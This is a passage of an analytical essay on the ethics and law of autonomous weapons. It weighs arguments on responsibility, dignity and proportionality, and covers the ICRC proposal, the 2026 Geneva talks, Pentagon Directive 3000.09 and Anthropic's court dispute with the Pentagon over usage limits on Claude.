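The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes make choices they couldn't predict. The commander who sent the aircraft didn't choose that target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed and that using such a weapon is therefore wrong. He compares it to sending child soldiers into war, because adults can't fully control them and they are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

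Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that engineering already deals with this problem. Regulators decide how often a product may fail, and people are to blame if they set that limit too loosely or supply a product that doesn't meet it. If everyone did their job and a rare failure still killed someone, the death might be nobody's fault, as with some deaths in ordinary war. This is a good reply, but it works only if someone has set a tolerable failure rate for civilian harm.

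Requiring that someone be to blame for each wrongful death could also lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint would wrongly kill ten civilians in a year, each time with someone to blame, while a machine would wrongly kill five with nobody to blame. Ruling out the machine on Sparrow's principle that someone must be responsible would mean five more civilian deaths. His principle is more convincing as a reason to assign responsibility before a weapon is used than as a reason to accept those extra deaths.

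A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This identifies who is legally answerable, though Sparrow would question whether it is fair to blame an officer for something the officer couldn't foresee. Human control also doesn't guarantee accountability. People fired the missiles that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, but nobody in the Navy faced discipline.

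### Human dignity

The best-known version of the dignity argument comes from a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. He asked whether it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if autonomous weapons complied with the law and saved lives on average. He argued that a machine has no morals and no life to lose, so it can't understand what it is taking from someone.

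One reply is that an artillery shell fired at map coordinates ten miles away doesn't understand this either, and a soldier who kills out of hatred shows his victims no more respect. Heyns's supporters can answer that a person at least chose where to aim the shell. More than 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines, whose victims nobody chooses. But they did so mainly because mines kill civilians for years after a war, so the ban doesn't clearly support a rule about dignity.

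Evidence can't settle this dispute, because Heyns's objection doesn't depend on how many people die. Anyone who gives dignity absolute priority has to accept that, if machines turned out to be safer, leaving these decisions to humans would mean more civilian deaths.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has adopted the argument. He said in May 2025 that machines with the power to kill without human control were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. The UN human rights office has relied more on the other objections, raising concerns about accountability and whether machines can make the assessments the law requires.

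### Does proportionality need a human judge?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, points out in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the laws of war are unlike the rules of chess. A chess program can list every legal move, but "excessive" has no meaning until someone interprets it for a particular attack. Asaro concludes that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill, much as a court shouldn't let a machine decide a verdict.

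Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military lawyers, reply in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that people can make the judgement before a mission. People could decide how much civilian harm each kind of target would justify, choose cautious figures, and load them into the weapon. The weapon would then compare its estimate of the harm with those limits.

How well this works depends on the mission. For a one-hour attack on tanks in an empty desert, a commander can foresee most of what matters. Over three months in a city, figures chosen beforehand can't reflect changing circumstances, which is also the weakness of casualty thresholds set by rank.

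One version of Asaro's argument would apply however good the software became. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that even a machine that always reached the right answer wouldn't be acting for the right reasons, because it has no reasons of its own. They suggest that we would object to a soldier who killed only lawful targets but did it out of hatred, and that a machine has a similar defect. I find this less persuasive than Asaro's point about interpretation, since the people in the house next to the target gain nothing from the attacker's good motives.

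### If the machine made fewer errors

The four arguments come apart once the machine is assumed to be safer than a person, and again when its target is a rocket.

| Argument | If the machine made fewer errors | Attacking a person | Intercepting a rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may obey the law better | Becomes much stronger | Applies | Applies |
| Nobody is responsible | Remains, but for fewer deaths | Applies | Applies to mistakes, such as hitting an airliner |
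| Killing by machine violates dignity | Unaffected | Applies fully | Doesn't apply to an unmanned rocket |
| Proportionality needs judgement | Remains only if the judgement has to be a person's | Applies | Applies mainly to falling debris |

Heyns's objection is the only one that a safer machine would not address at all, and it is also the one that applies least to interception. Nobody is on board a rocket, and the people in the town below would presumably want the battery to fire by itself if waiting for approval meant the rocket would land. The Tornado and Flight 655 show that crews and software can mistake an aircraft carrying people for a weapon, but the objection in those cases is to the mistake.

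The dignity objection also applies to defensive systems, because of the protected-area map. A family whose village is given a value of zero on that map could fairly complain that the system treats them as worthless. Requiring a person to approve each launch wouldn't correct this, because people assigned the value in the first place.

### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any that target people.

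For other autonomous weapons it recommends limits:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
- on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates;
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians;
- on the design, so that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

After the November 2026 conference, the ICRC again called for the two bans and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons, according to Anews, a Turkish news site.

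The ban on targeting people is the clearest part of the proposal. An inspector wouldn't need to estimate an error rate to see that a drone searches for human shapes. Negotiators would still have to decide hard cases, such as whether the ban covers a weapon that targets trucks but also kills their drivers. The term "predictable" is much vaguer. A missile that hits the wrong object once in 1,000 shots is predictable in one sense, but the proposal doesn't specify whether that rate is acceptable.

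Iron Dome would meet most of these limits, since it fires at rockets over a known area and its crew can intervene. It couldn't meet a rule against operating near civilians, because it exists to protect them. The ICRC offers that limit only as an example, so a treaty could exempt interception.

The proposal has a larger gap on the attacking side. It covers autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven. Neither ban would therefore have applied to the strikes in Gaza that Israeli officers described, or to the strike on the school in Minab.

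### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in Geneva, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing a Swiss broadcast report. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency drawing on Reuters, lists Israel as another opponent.

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that it already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. In a paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States also argued that autonomy could help civilians, for example through munitions that disarm themselves if they miss, or better forecasts of a strike's effects. A ban written before anyone knows what the technology can do might block such improvements. Russia has likewise said at the talks that existing law is sufficient. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington group, makes a separate argument about sovereignty,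 telling Fox News that international commitments can have lasting, unintended consequences.

This case is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. A government that ignores the rule against attacking civilians would probably also ignore a rule about software, and inspectors would struggle to verify what code a missile runs.

But saying that the law applies doesn't establish what it requires of a machine. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where a force can use AI in the steps leading to a strike. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that a force needs "a confidence level" that the system will stay within the law. One state might accept 90 percent and another insist on 99.9, and both could claim to be following the same treaty. A new agreement could narrow that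 difference, but only if its drafters are specific.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

In 2019 the parties to the talks endorsed eleven principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that people must retain responsibility for using them. In a 2023 report, the group of government experts agreed that states must not use such a weapon if it can't comply with the law. It also called for states, when necessary, to limit the weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits resemble part of the ICRC's list but aren't part of a treaty.

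Anews reports that before the November 2026 conference, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference start formal negotiations on binding rules.

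That proposal failed. According to the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the final mandate uses "develop" instead. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and are due to recommend its legal form in 2028. It could become a new protocol to the CCW. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were following the existing protocols.

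Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because states now have a mandate to write an instrument, not just discuss one, but Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The countries that blocked negotiations this year can also block a protocol in 2028.

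The 163 votes are also limited evidence of support for a treaty. An "instrument" doesn't have to be binding, and Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. Some of the 163 must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

States that want a treaty could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and they could probably get one faster. Stop Killer Robots has already named the Assembly as an alternative. But the treaty wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined. The ban on anti-personnel mines came about in a similar way, after consensus talks in the CCW failed to produce one, and none of those three states has joined it.

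### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the result.

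Reviewers ask, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a particular military objective. Most weapons pass that test in some setting. A drone that often mistakes buses for tanks might be lawful in a desert with no buses, so a useful review has to state the conditions under which the weapon may be used, and commanders have to know them. Software that learns or receives updates may also need a new review when its behaviour changes.

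It isn't always clear what needs a review. Article 36 covers a "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and lawyers can argue about whether a program that only ranks targets falls under either term. If a state decides that it doesn't, the software may reach a targeting cell without an Article 36 review, even though its errors can determine which building a bomb hits.

The Pentagon has been shortening some of these reviews. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon.

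There is a reasonable case for a quick legal review, since troops without a defence against drones can die while they wait for approval. The ten days also start only once the lawyers have the information, so the limit doesn't apply to testing. But a lawyer who doubts the test results has little time to ask for better ones, and an interceptor that works well over a desert base could still endanger people in a city.

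### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately loose standard. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

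The directive is more specific about process, requiring developers to show that a system works in realistic conditions and completes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If the system can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Developers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and test the system again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

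The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a covered weapon before formal development. The policy chief and the vice chairman review it again with the head of acquisition before it goes into service. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens.

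The directive exempts supervised defensive systems from the senior review if they protect a crewed ship or a staffed base from sudden or overwhelming attack and target objects rather than people. This is roughly the same distinction between rockets and people that the dignity argument implies, although the directive's stated reason for the exemption is the speed of such attacks.

The performance requirements contain no numbers. According to the Department of War's official summary, a system must have demonstrated "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". The 2012 version, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an unintended engagement as one that damages people or objects the operators didn't mean to target. This includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which it defines by reference to the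 law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and ethical risks. The organization campaigns for a treaty, so a national policy was unlikely to satisfy it. But its criticism has some merit, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and has to notify Congress only afterward.

In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed an update rather than a replacement. The 90 days ran out by the end of September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

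The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines.

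A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. That could be true of current systems without being true of those the doctrine expects. The doctrine's new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm, but the public can't judge it because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

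### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about whether a supplier can set limits that the law doesn't. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in the petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

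Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the later dates from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

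The government argues that it can't rely on a model that may decline tasks the government considers lawful and necessary. This is a serious democratic concern, because voters can remove the officials who set military policy but not a company's executives. Anthropic replies that it stated its restrictions openly and that the designation punished it for its views on AI safety. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can also choose another supplier, which is less severe than barring contractors from using the product in their defence work.

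Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California struck down the designation under a law concerning the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a law that covers manipulation by "any person", whether hostile or not.

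On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. It accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but that this didn't change the outcome. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

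On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A former CIA director and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who filed briefs in support (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

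By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. The California ruling remains in force, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the other law.

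The White House has since made its position general policy in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. It also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

This litigation will not decide how well civilians are protected. Anthropic's restriction concerned fully autonomous killing, so it didn't rule out the reported use of Claude in Iran. The Pentagon's preferred term, "all lawful uses", leaves the limits to the laws of war and the department's own directives.

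### Is there a measurable standard?

None of these rules sets a measurable standard of civilian protection. Several contain conditions that an outsider with access could check, but these conditions concern the type of weapon or the steps officials followed.

| Rule or proposal | What someone could check | Limit on civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Whether expected harm was excessive, attack by attack | No number |
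| Article 36 | Whether the state reviewed the weapon | None of its own |
| CCW experts' report of 2023 | Whether the user limited targets, area and time | No number |
| ICRC proposal | Whether the weapon targets people | No number |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether tests took place and officials approved | "Unacceptable" harm, undefined |
| Anthropic's terms | Whether Claude is part of an autonomous weapon | None |

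A rule can protect people without setting a numerical limit on errors. If states banned autonomous weapons that target people and obeyed the ban, inspectors wouldn't need to know how often such weapons mistake a farmer for a fighter. The error rate matters a great deal for weapons that remain legal, but the rules for those weapons use words such as "appropriate" and "predictable" instead of setting a numerical limit.

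A single worldwide figure would be hard to defend, because a false-alarm rate that is tolerable over open sea could be disastrous above a city. Governments would also worry that publishing a figure would help an enemy. States could more plausibly agree that each of them must set a figure for each weapon and place of use before deploying it, record the test results, and let someone outside the programme see both. That would also provide the tolerable failure rate that Simpson and Müller's answer to Sparrow depends on.

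The nearest official opportunity for this in the United States is NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions" but leaves others to specify what a system must do. It doesn't require the testing methods to include a limit on harm to civilians, and some of the methods may be classified.
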